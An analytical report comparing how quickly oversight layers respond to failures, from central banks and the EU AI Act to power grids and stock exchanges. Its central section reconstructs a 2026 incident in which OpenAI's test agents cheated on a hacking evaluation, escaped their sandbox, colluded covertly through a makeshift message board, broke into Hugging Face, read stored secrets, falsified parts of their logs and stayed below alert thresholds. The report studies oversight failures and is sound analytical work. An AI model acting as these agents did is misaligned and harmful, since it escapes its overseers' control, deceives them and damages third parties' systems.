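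Friedman found that the delay between a central bank's action and its effect could be long and hard to predict. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he compared the growth of the money supply with business activity over 18 economic cycles since 1870. On average, money growth peaked 16 months before business activity did, but the gap ranged from 6 to 29 months. A central bank could not tell whether its action would take effect in time or after the problem had passed.

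In *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1953), he had already worked out when such a policy does more harm than good. Let *σₓ* be the typical size of the economy's swings without the policy, *σᵧ* the typical size of the policy's own effects, and *r* the correlation between the two. The policy makes the swings smaller only if:

*r < −σᵧ / (2σₓ)*

A perfectly timed policy pushes the economy down exactly when it is up, so the correlation *r* between the policy's effects and the economy's swings is −1. If the policy is as strong as the swings, *r* has to be below −0.5 to reduce them. A policy with random timing has an *r* of zero and makes the swings larger. For a regular cycle, *r* reaches −0.5 when the policy is late by a sixth of the cycle's length. Feedback loops have the same limit. Friedman concluded that a central bank should follow a fixed rule for money growth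 instead of trying to correct each swing.

Political scientists have found that governments also respond unevenly. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied yearly changes in American federal spending since the 1940s. Most programmes changed very little in most years, and a few changed enormously. Both extremes were far more common than they would be if governments adjusted steadily to new information. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this to institutional friction, the difficulty of getting enough people to pay attention and agree. Pressure builds with little effect until it overcomes the friction, and then policy changes abruptly.

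Friction delays the response to a growing problem. If a legislature acts only when it receives 1,000 complaints a month, and complaints start at 10 a month and double every two months, it will begin to act after just over 13 months. With a threshold of 500, it would begin only two months sooner. Few cases match an average such as the GAO's four years, since some problems get attention at once and others get it only after a scandal.

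Gary Marchant applied similar concerns to technology in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He called the gap between technology and its oversight the pacing problem, and attributed it to technologies developing faster while legislatures and regulators became slower. Amin and colleagues connect the pacing problem with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

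The best defence of a slow legislature is the dilemma described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which warns that governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Both positions seem reasonable for harms that build up over years, but if the first incident is severe and irreversible, the evidence from it would come too late to protect its victims.

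The pacing problem is also easy to exaggerate. Italy's order shows that a general law can apply to a new technology from the day the technology is released. Laws lag furthest behind technology where officials need a new power, or where a rule has to describe the technology in detail.

### The EU AI Act

A detailed law can take years, as the EU's AI Act did. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and the negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025.

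The duties for high-risk systems, which were the core of the original proposal, have still not started. Most were due to apply from August 2026, and the rest, for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, from August 2027. The technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late, so the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These dates are more than six and a half years and more than seven years after the original proposal.

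The EU has postponed the first group of duties by 16 months. If the time horizon of AI models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 20-fold in that time. Many of the duties, such as keeping records and assigning a competent person to oversee the system, will still be useful because they don't depend on what the latest model can do. But a risk assessment method that experts settled in 2026 could be badly out of date by the time companies have to use it.

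The Act mainly sets constraints in advance, and no single harm prompted it in 2021, so its delay also differs from a slow response to an incident. The Act can still help against slow harms such as discrimination in hiring.

The postponement itself was quick, taking less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to the regulation of 8 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun. It probably helped that there was a fixed date everyone wanted to avoid, and that a delay is easier to agree on than the substance of a rule.

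### Grok and the ban on nudification

The EU needed much less time to ban "nudification", the use of AI to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. At the end of December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit pictures with one click using Grok, the AI model of its sister company xAI. Many used it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 of 4.6 million images, so the exact figures are uncertain, especially for the images of children, which were rarer.

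| Date | Days since 29 December 2025 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | 7 | Ofcom, the British regulator, contacts X |
| 9 January | 11 | X restricts Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | 12 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | 16 | X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
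| 26 January | 28 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X |
| 8 July | 191 | The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus, which contains the ban |
| 2 December | 338 | The ban applies |

Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute. If the rate was steady, stopping them completely after two days would have prevented about four-fifths of them. Harm to each person pictured came much sooner, because a published image can be copied within minutes. None of the responses in the table could have prevented that harm. X could have prevented it by testing the tool before release or by never allowing such edits.

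The company's first steps were also incomplete. Non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app after 9 January, and Reuters journalists who tested Grok later that month found that it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests. The 16 days X took to make its second announcement are therefore a lower limit on its response time.

These figures count from the end of December, when the number of images surged. The website 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in photographs on request. Counted from that report, X's first restriction took about eight months and the EU ban about 19. Part of that extra time reflects the institutional friction that Jones and Baumgartner describe. The harm existed in May, but few people with the power to stop it paid attention until it became a scandal.

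The regulators that acted in January used powers they already had. Indonesia could block a service within days. Ofcom and the Commission could open investigations, which put pressure on X but did not themselves stop any images. The new ban depended on lucky timing. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the surge, and although the original text did not contain the ban, legislators were able to add it because the bill was still pending and had to pass by August. Otherwise, they would have had to start from the beginning with a new bill.

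The European Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban on these apps took effect on schedule. Eleven months is fast for a legislature, but it was too slow to protect the people in the first three million images. The ban can still protect others if authorities enforce it quickly when the next such tool appears.

### Response times by layer

The times below cover different parts of the response, so they can't simply be added together. The fast cases are well-known examples and don't show how long a response usually takes.

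| Layer | Time | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated safeguard | Within 15 minutes | Detection of an agent's behaviour at OpenAI | One incident |
| Duty staff: drivers | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds | From a request to taking the wheel | 26 people in a simulator |
| Duty staff: AI company | About two and a half hours | From the start of a review to the end of the OpenAI run | One incident |
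| Company security | 14 days; 122 for espionage | Detection of an intruder | Medians among Mandiant's clients |
| Executives | A little over three days to a partial fix, about five to a full one | The whole response to the flattering ChatGPT update | One incident, in OpenAI's own account |
| Board | 23 days | Average wait for the next regular meeting | Calculated from surveys of large US companies |
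| Regulator using existing powers | 10 to 12 days | From a data leak or surge of harm to an order or block | Two fast cases, Italy and Indonesia |
| Regulator writing a rule | About four years, with a range of one to 14 | From the start of work to the final rule | 16 US case studies |
| Legislature, fast case | 46 days | From the Senate's vote on a rewritten bill to signature in Illinois | One law, largely copied from other states |
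| Legislature, ordinary case | About a year and a half | From proposal to adoption in the EU | Average for laws agreed at first reading, 2014 to 2019 |
| Legislature, complex law | More than six and a half years | From the AI Act's proposal to its first high-risk duties | One law, with the end date still ahead |

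## How did each layer respond when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies later published timelines, with many events timed to the minute, so we can measure how quickly several oversight layers responded to the same event. Times below are in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of San Francisco.

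The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. These 198 tasks were a major reason the agents cheated, and the cheating included the break-in at Hugging Face.

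### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file, so it left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and left their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around the same time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access. The breach of Hugging Face came 46 days later. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists the agents' earlier activity among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

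The lost time mattered because OpenAI was about to train another model in the same environment. That training began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The team that noticed the behaviour in May had given the company just over two weeks to clean up the environment before then. The new model could read notes that earlier agents had left, and it went on to drive most of the intrusion. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that some agents had earned rewards for unauthorised shortcuts. More serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also risen sharply during one of the training runs.

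On Saturday 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and identified the message board. With 14 days left, the on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so once the responders had traced the alert to such a test, they may have thought this explained it. This is a guess, but it would be an easy mistake to make.

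### The shutdown of 5 July and the restart of 7 July

The agents used the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the responders opened the incident. OpenAI reported the software's flaw to its maker the same day.

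This repair was quick. But OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI had closed the earlier route, but agents still looked for others because many of their tasks were still impossible and the model was still persistent.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board when they oversaw the restart, and did not see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board more than a week earlier, on 27 June, but the information had stayed with them.

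### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. More than 50 of them found it within a few hours, and others joined as OpenAI, unaware of the board, launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board up to 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

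| Time | Event | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials that it found on the internet | 19 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives internal data to an agent | 0 |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share credentials for Hugging Face's live systems | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 and a half hours |
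| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator's control of several groups of servers | 18 hours |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code | 44 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access | 58 hours |

The harm time depends on which of these events Hugging Face could have tolerated. It was less than half an hour if losing any live credentials was too much, and 18 hours if the limit was losing control of whole groups of servers. Hugging Face's response took 58 hours, which was too slow by either standard, although the final damage was limited. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with the tests they were taking.

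Hugging Face's tools noticed the attack. According to *the agent was cheating on a test*, by the security company Anzenna, they combined several weak signals into one clear one but did not raise its priority, so the system never called the on-call staff. Hugging Face has not published the time of that signal, so it is impossible to say how many of the 58 hours were lost this way. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

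Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident and summarised it for the training organisation SANS, adds that the agents' early probes individually fell below the thresholds for escalation. Anyone who makes thousands of small attempts, most of which fail, can stay below such thresholds for a long time.

To understand what had happened, the responders first asked leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. It completed the analysis in hours, and says such work would usually take days.

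### An action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds over those 108 hours. But daily totals in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian technology firm noze, work out at one action every 76 seconds on 10 July and one every 11 seconds on 11 July.

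Hugging Face could not see the first 4,914 actions, which took place on other companies' systems before the agents touched its own. The number of agents contributed a lot to the pace, so no single agent needed to be especially fast. If 700 agents had shared the actions of 11 July equally, each would have taken one about every two hours. The actual rate was certainly higher, because Hugging Face recovered only part of what the agents did.

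At a minute per recorded action, one person would have needed more than seven working weeks to read them all, but nobody had to read them all to cut off the network. The pace hurt the defenders mainly by hiding the few successful actions among thousands of failed ones. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the company's conclusion that "volume is what changes the defensive problem."

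The attack had also begun to slow before Hugging Face stopped it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The number of recovered actions fell by about half that day. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended together. OpenAI did not end them in response to the attack, because it did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. If the runs reached a preset limit, that limit, which OpenAI had set for other reasons, did more to contain the attack than any of OpenAI's monitors.

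### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not know that agents running on its computers had carried out the attack.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, about five in the morning in San Francisco, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about agents inside OpenAI's own systems. It had no obvious connection with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and took control of one of the machines running their test environment. A faster response to the alert could have prevented both.

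The earlier OpenAI case that Pistillo and colleagues describe took about two and a half hours from the alert to the end of the run. This response took more than twice as long just to begin stopping runs, and finishing the job took days:

- **20 July:** OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocks the evaluation from running at all.
- **23 July:** Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the family of experimental models.
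- **25 July:** OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that drove the attack and of models derived from it.
- **29 July:** Staff find and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been in light use.

The last of these came ten days after the alert. On 19 July OpenAI had no quick way to find every copy. It is now building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given kind across the company.

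OpenAI's responders learned on 20 July, almost by accident, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had found some of the company's credentials among the agents' files and asked it to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the breach.

Leveson's model of accidents predicts trouble when two controllers have no common superior nearby. OpenAI and Hugging Face had none, and no regulator was watching both networks. A routine request between their security teams made up for this, but it could have come much later if the agents had not left the credentials where responders could find them.

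### Executives and the board

OpenAI's executives received regular reports once the company knew the scope of the incident. The company as a whole then made large decisions fairly quickly. By four days after the public disclosure, it had stopped training the model. Sabin reports that in August it was still pausing some other work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

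The board's response is harder to time because OpenAI does not say when directors learned of the incident, met about it or decided anything. OpenAI says that the board's Safety and Security Committee provides independent oversight, and that the company's repairs and investigation went through its usual safety governance. A board that waited for its next ordinary meeting would probably have met after training was halted, since the halt came 14 days after the breach and the average wait for a board meeting at a large American company is 23 days.

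Directors could have made a difference before the breach. It came 60 days after the first message on 12 May, which left time for at least one ordinary board meeting at most large companies. If the board had known to ask how many times agents had broken out of their test environments that quarter, it might have learned about the May observations.

### Regulators and legislatures

No public authority helped stop the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and every government learned of it on the same day from OpenAI's disclosure. A series of inquiries and proposals followed.

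| Layer | First known response after the breach | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's security staff | Cut off the intruders' network access | About two and a half days |
| OpenAI's monitoring | An alert about other activity by its agents | Eight days |
| OpenAI's duty staff | Began stopping the runs | Eight and a half days |
| OpenAI as a company | Public disclosure, then a halt to training | 10 days, then 14 |
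| OpenAI's board | No dated action | Unknown |
| State attorneys general | A subpoena from Alabama | About six weeks |
| US Congress | A kill-switch bill, reported on 23 July; letters from House Democrats in August; a Senate hearing on 30 September | 12 days for the bill, 81 for the hearing |
| United Nations | A brief from a UN panel in September | Between 7 and 12 weeks |

California's SB 53 was the most relevant law in force, but the state found that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold, which requires actual harm for most kinds of incident. Requiring a report would have added little speed. If the law's 15-day reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the company could have waited until 4 August, two weeks after it actually told the public. A law that required companies to report any escape from a test environment, even one that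 caused no harm, might have been more useful, because it could have covered the events of May and June.

Alabama's attorney general demanded documents without needing an AI law, and other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records. Schneier on Security asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from its laboratory. A prosecution might make companies more careful with the next test, but courts move far too slowly to intervene in a test already under way.

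Legislators introduced the bill within days of the news, but it gives nobody any power until it becomes law. Even if an official had already had a kill switch on 11 July, it probably would not have helped, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew there was anything to switch off.

### What the outside investigators could check

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and it let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work on its premises for six days. Their investigation is valuable evidence about the agents' behavior, but it does not settle how people at OpenAI acted, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

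The agreed dates for the review by Wijk and colleagues ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the signs in May and the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The duty staff made their decision on 27 June, within the agreed dates, but the review's questions did not cover it. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, though the investigators state that, apart from redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

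The volume of material was also a problem for Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was one of the two involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments, and the investigators had to reconstruct the time of each action.

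They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some of their drafting and editing but not their substantive claims.

The two companies' timelines differ. According to noze, Hugging Face's reconstruction shows that at 04:01 on 9 July the agents began running commands with full control of an outside machine they used as a base. OpenAI's first confirmed case of this is at 11:34, more than seven hours later. That gap does not matter when delays last for days, but it would matter a great deal to anyone judging a 30-minute response.

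### Speed, detection, interpretation or authority

People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach, and each time they had days or weeks to act, so the agents' speed explains little of what went wrong at the company.

| Date | Time left before the breach | Who knew what | What prevented a lasting correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 46 days | An internal team had seen the messages and the internet access | The company did not act on it |
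| 27 June | 14 days | Duty staff had traced an alert to the agents and their message board | They judged that the run could continue |
| 5 July | 6 days | Responders knew that agents had taken over a server, but their leaders did not know about the message board | They repaired the server and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | 3 days | No alert reached anyone | Nobody knew that agents were on the internet again |

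Speed mattered more once the agents were inside Hugging Face, where they stole the first live credentials in 26 minutes. It would be unreasonable to expect duty staff to notice, understand and stop that so quickly on a Saturday, but a response within 12 hours would have kept the agents from taking over whole groups of servers.

Detection failed between 8 and 19 July. Agents were on the internet for eleven and a half days before OpenAI's tools raised an alert, and efforts to stop them began five and a half hours after the alert. Slow detection therefore accounted for about 98% of the delay in that period. Looking only at the records from 8 July onward, better monitoring would seem to be the whole solution.

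Earlier, on 27 June, detection worked. The people who investigated the alert correctly identified what the agents were doing. But they did not understand the significance of supposedly isolated agents cooperating, on a channel nobody had given them, to get around the limits of a test. Interpretation was the most important limit, and poor escalation made it worse because the leaders who might have interpreted the activity differently still did not know about the message board a week later.

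This judgment has the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it does not publish how many similar alerts were harmless. If there were hundreds, letting this run continue may have been a reasonable mistake. Stopping the run on 27 June might also have achieved little by itself. OpenAI stopped it on 5 July, for a more alarming reason, and the agents were back on the internet within three days. A halt would have needed to last until somebody understood why the agents kept trying to get out.

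It is unclear whether the duty staff had enough authority. Responders took a server offline on 5 July and stopped runs on 19 July, each time within hours, so somebody on duty could evidently take such steps. But the on-call staff on 27 June only "advised", which suggests that another person may have made the decision. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity when agents misbehave, which implies that the company itself had some doubt about this.

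In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) blames an ordinary failure of isolation, in which OpenAI ran hostile code in an environment where every agent could reach one shared service with network access. For decades, engineers have built sandboxes on the assumption that they will fail, and on his view a better-designed one would have made a response unnecessary. That is probably true of this attack, and it is a strong argument for setting constraints in advance. But people who can recognise a failure are still needed, because OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents, and they escaped through flaws that the software's maker did not know about.

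### Would the new monitoring have been in time?

OpenAI has since extended a type of monitoring that covers an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI writes that the current version, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The page would have gone out by about 04:38 on 10 July, five hours before an agent shared the first Hugging Face credentials that the others later used. If staff had then taken as long as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs by about 10:12, more than 18 hours before the breach.

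The claim is plausible because the agents were often explicit in their reasoning about wanting to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues quote many examples. But OpenAI made this estimate itself, after its engineers already knew the details of the event, and gave no figure for false alarms. A monitor that pages staff about every agent that considers cheating could wake them so often that they stop taking it seriously.

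It also assumes that the person paged would have stopped the run. The people on call on 27 June got an alert two weeks before the breach, rather than one day before, and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule might have changed the outcome in June even without the new monitor, because the responders could explain the alert that day but could not have shown that it was false.

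## How do power grids, stock exchanges, nuclear plants and banks handle fast failures?

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule sets a response in advance because people may not understand a fault in time. The operators of power grids, exchanges and nuclear plants have done the same for decades. Bank supervisors have no equally fast way to stop a bank run.

### Power grids

European grids run at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. When a power station fails, the other generators lose some of their rotational energy and slow down, so the frequency falls across the whole network. If it falls far enough, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid can black out within seconds. Power stations can detect the shortage immediately from the falling frequency, so they can respond without waiting for a message.

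Grid operators use three layers of control, arranged much like the nested loops of cascade control:

| Layer | What starts it | Time allowed for full effect | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control | Each participating power station or battery, from its own measurement | 30 seconds | Stops the frequency from falling further |
| Secondary control | A central computer in each operator's area | 5 minutes | Returns the frequency to 50 Hz |
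| Tertiary control | Staff in the control room | 12.5 minutes | Replaces the secondary reserve |

The five-minute and 12.5-minute limits come from *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Some slower reserves also exist.

In primary control, a station adds more power the further the frequency falls below 50 Hz. Stations in continental Europe hold 3,000 megawatts in reserve for this and use all of it when the frequency is 0.2 Hz too low. If a 1,500-megawatt plant fails, they stop the fall at roughly 49.9 Hz. Primary control can't bring the frequency back to 50 Hz, because the stations withdraw the extra power as the frequency rises. Secondary control removes the remaining error by giving selected stations new set points, which also frees the primary reserve for the next failure.

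The primary layer can run out of energy. Batteries can respond for only a short time, according to ACER, the EU's energy regulator, so EU law requires a minimum period of operation of between 15 and 30 minutes. The reserve that staff order arrives in 12.5 minutes, before a battery that meets the minimum is empty.

People make most of their decisions before a failure. Planners choose a reference incident, the largest sudden loss that the grid has to survive, which ENTSO-E (2012) describes as the basic criterion for sizing the primary reserve. In continental Europe it is 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Operators also test a supplier's speed before they accept its reserve, according to ENTSO-E (2018). At that time, national limits for secondary control, which computers carry out, ranged from 2 to 15 minutes. A common limit of five minutes took effect in December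 2024, seven years after the EU regulation that called for common rules.

If the reserves are too small, relays disconnect customers without human approval. In continental Europe this load shedding starts when the frequency falls to 49 Hz and continues in steps down to 48 Hz, by which point it has cut off nearly half of demand. On 4 November 2006 a German operator switched off a power line so a cruise ship could pass beneath it, without thoroughly checking the consequences. Other lines overloaded, and the European grid split into three parts. The western part was about 9,000 megawatts short. Relays cut off more than 15 million households within seconds, the frequency stopped falling at about 49 Hz, and staff restored nearly everyone's power within two hours.

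Load shedding, which disconnects customers to make up for a shortage of power, failed to prevent a blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The voltage rose too high, which made generators disconnect one after another, and the frequency then collapsed. The relays worked as designed, but both countries lost power within seconds. Load shedding was unsuited to this failure because voltage tends to rise further when demand falls.

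### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Exchanges also use automatic stops, and the best-known one lasted five seconds. At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that trading volume during that day's crash averaged nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and a program following this rule would sell nearly eight times as fast at that volume.

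The contracts' price fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders made the crash worse by trading ahead of slower participants when buyers were scarce, but did not cause it.

Near the end of the fall, stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, were triggering one another. The exchange's computers pause trading if such a chain would move the price by more than 6 points, about half of 1%. According to Duffy (2010), *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, the price fell from 1,062 to 1,056 and set off this pause at 2:45:28. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the computers matched none of them. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

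Duffy chaired the company that owned the exchange, so he had an interest in crediting the pause. Buyers might have returned anyway. But shares in individual companies, which had no common pause, kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. More than two minutes later, Accenture's shares traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several shares, and Duffy believes this diverted orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no similar protection. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the regulators suspected the same.

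The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large fall, did not trigger that day. They were introduced after the 1987 crash. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, but at that time of day the breakers required a fall of 20%.

The five-second pause suited a shortage of buyers that lasted seconds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee agreed the pause had worked well but warned that it could be too short after major news. Five seconds isn't long enough for investors to work out what a war or a bankruptcy means for prices.

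### How long the new rules took

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, responded quickly by a regulator's standards:

| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | The SEC and the futures regulator release a preliminary report | 12 days |
| June 2010 | The SEC approves halts for individual shares | About five weeks |
| 1 October 2010 | The two regulators release their full report | Almost five months |
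| November 2010 | The SEC adopts a rule requiring brokers to limit orders before sending them | Six months |
| July to November 2011 | Brokers have to comply | 14 to almost 19 months |
| April 2013 | Price bands and lower market-wide thresholds take effect | Almost three years |

*Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) gives the dates of the two reports. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the first new halts stopped trading in a share for five minutes on every American exchange if the share's price moved by 10% within five minutes. Orders could therefore no longer move to an exchange that was still trading the share.

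The SEC had proposed the rule for brokers in January 2010, before the crash, so the crash was only part of the reason for the rule. The 2013 price bands prevent trades at prices too far from a share's recent average price. The revised market-wide circuit breakers halt trading for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day after it falls 20%. The index fell by more than 8% during the flash crash, so the new rules would have halted trading.

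### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule for brokers had been in force for about a year when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) contains the agency's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

In late July 2012 a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight Capital's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, new orders activated it. Without a working count, the server kept sending trades for customer orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second.

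Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error, beginning an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up, but their screen was delayed and did not show the position limits. Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

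One of Knight's accounts had a $2 million limit that could have been used to stop trading, but the firm had not connected it to the system that sent orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had built up at an even pace in that account, they would have passed the limit within the first second. A rule that stopped everything after 30 minutes of confusion would have been far too slow, because at an average loss of $10 million a minute, the firm would already have lost about $300 million.

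Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate the rule required. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It corrected that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC adopted a broader rule for the technology of exchanges and other important trading systems in November 2014. The rule applied a year later, more than three years after Knight's losses.

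### When trading halts make things worse

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Falls of 5% had been fairly common in the turmoil of 2015, and the gap to the second threshold was small. The index fell past both thresholds on Monday 4 January, the first trading day. On Thursday it fell 5% soon after the opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

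Trading halts on individual American shares caused a different problem on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges imposed 1,278 halts on 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to the SEC's later research. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders keep its price close to the value of those shares by buying one and selling the other. Although each halt followed its rule, traders could not tell what the funds were worth while many of the shares were halted or not yet trading, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

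A similar threshold sped up withdrawals from American money market funds, which many investors use like bank accounts. From 2016 a fund could charge for withdrawals or block them once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found that in March 2020 investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to this threshold. The SEC stopped tying withdrawal restrictions to the threshold in 2023.

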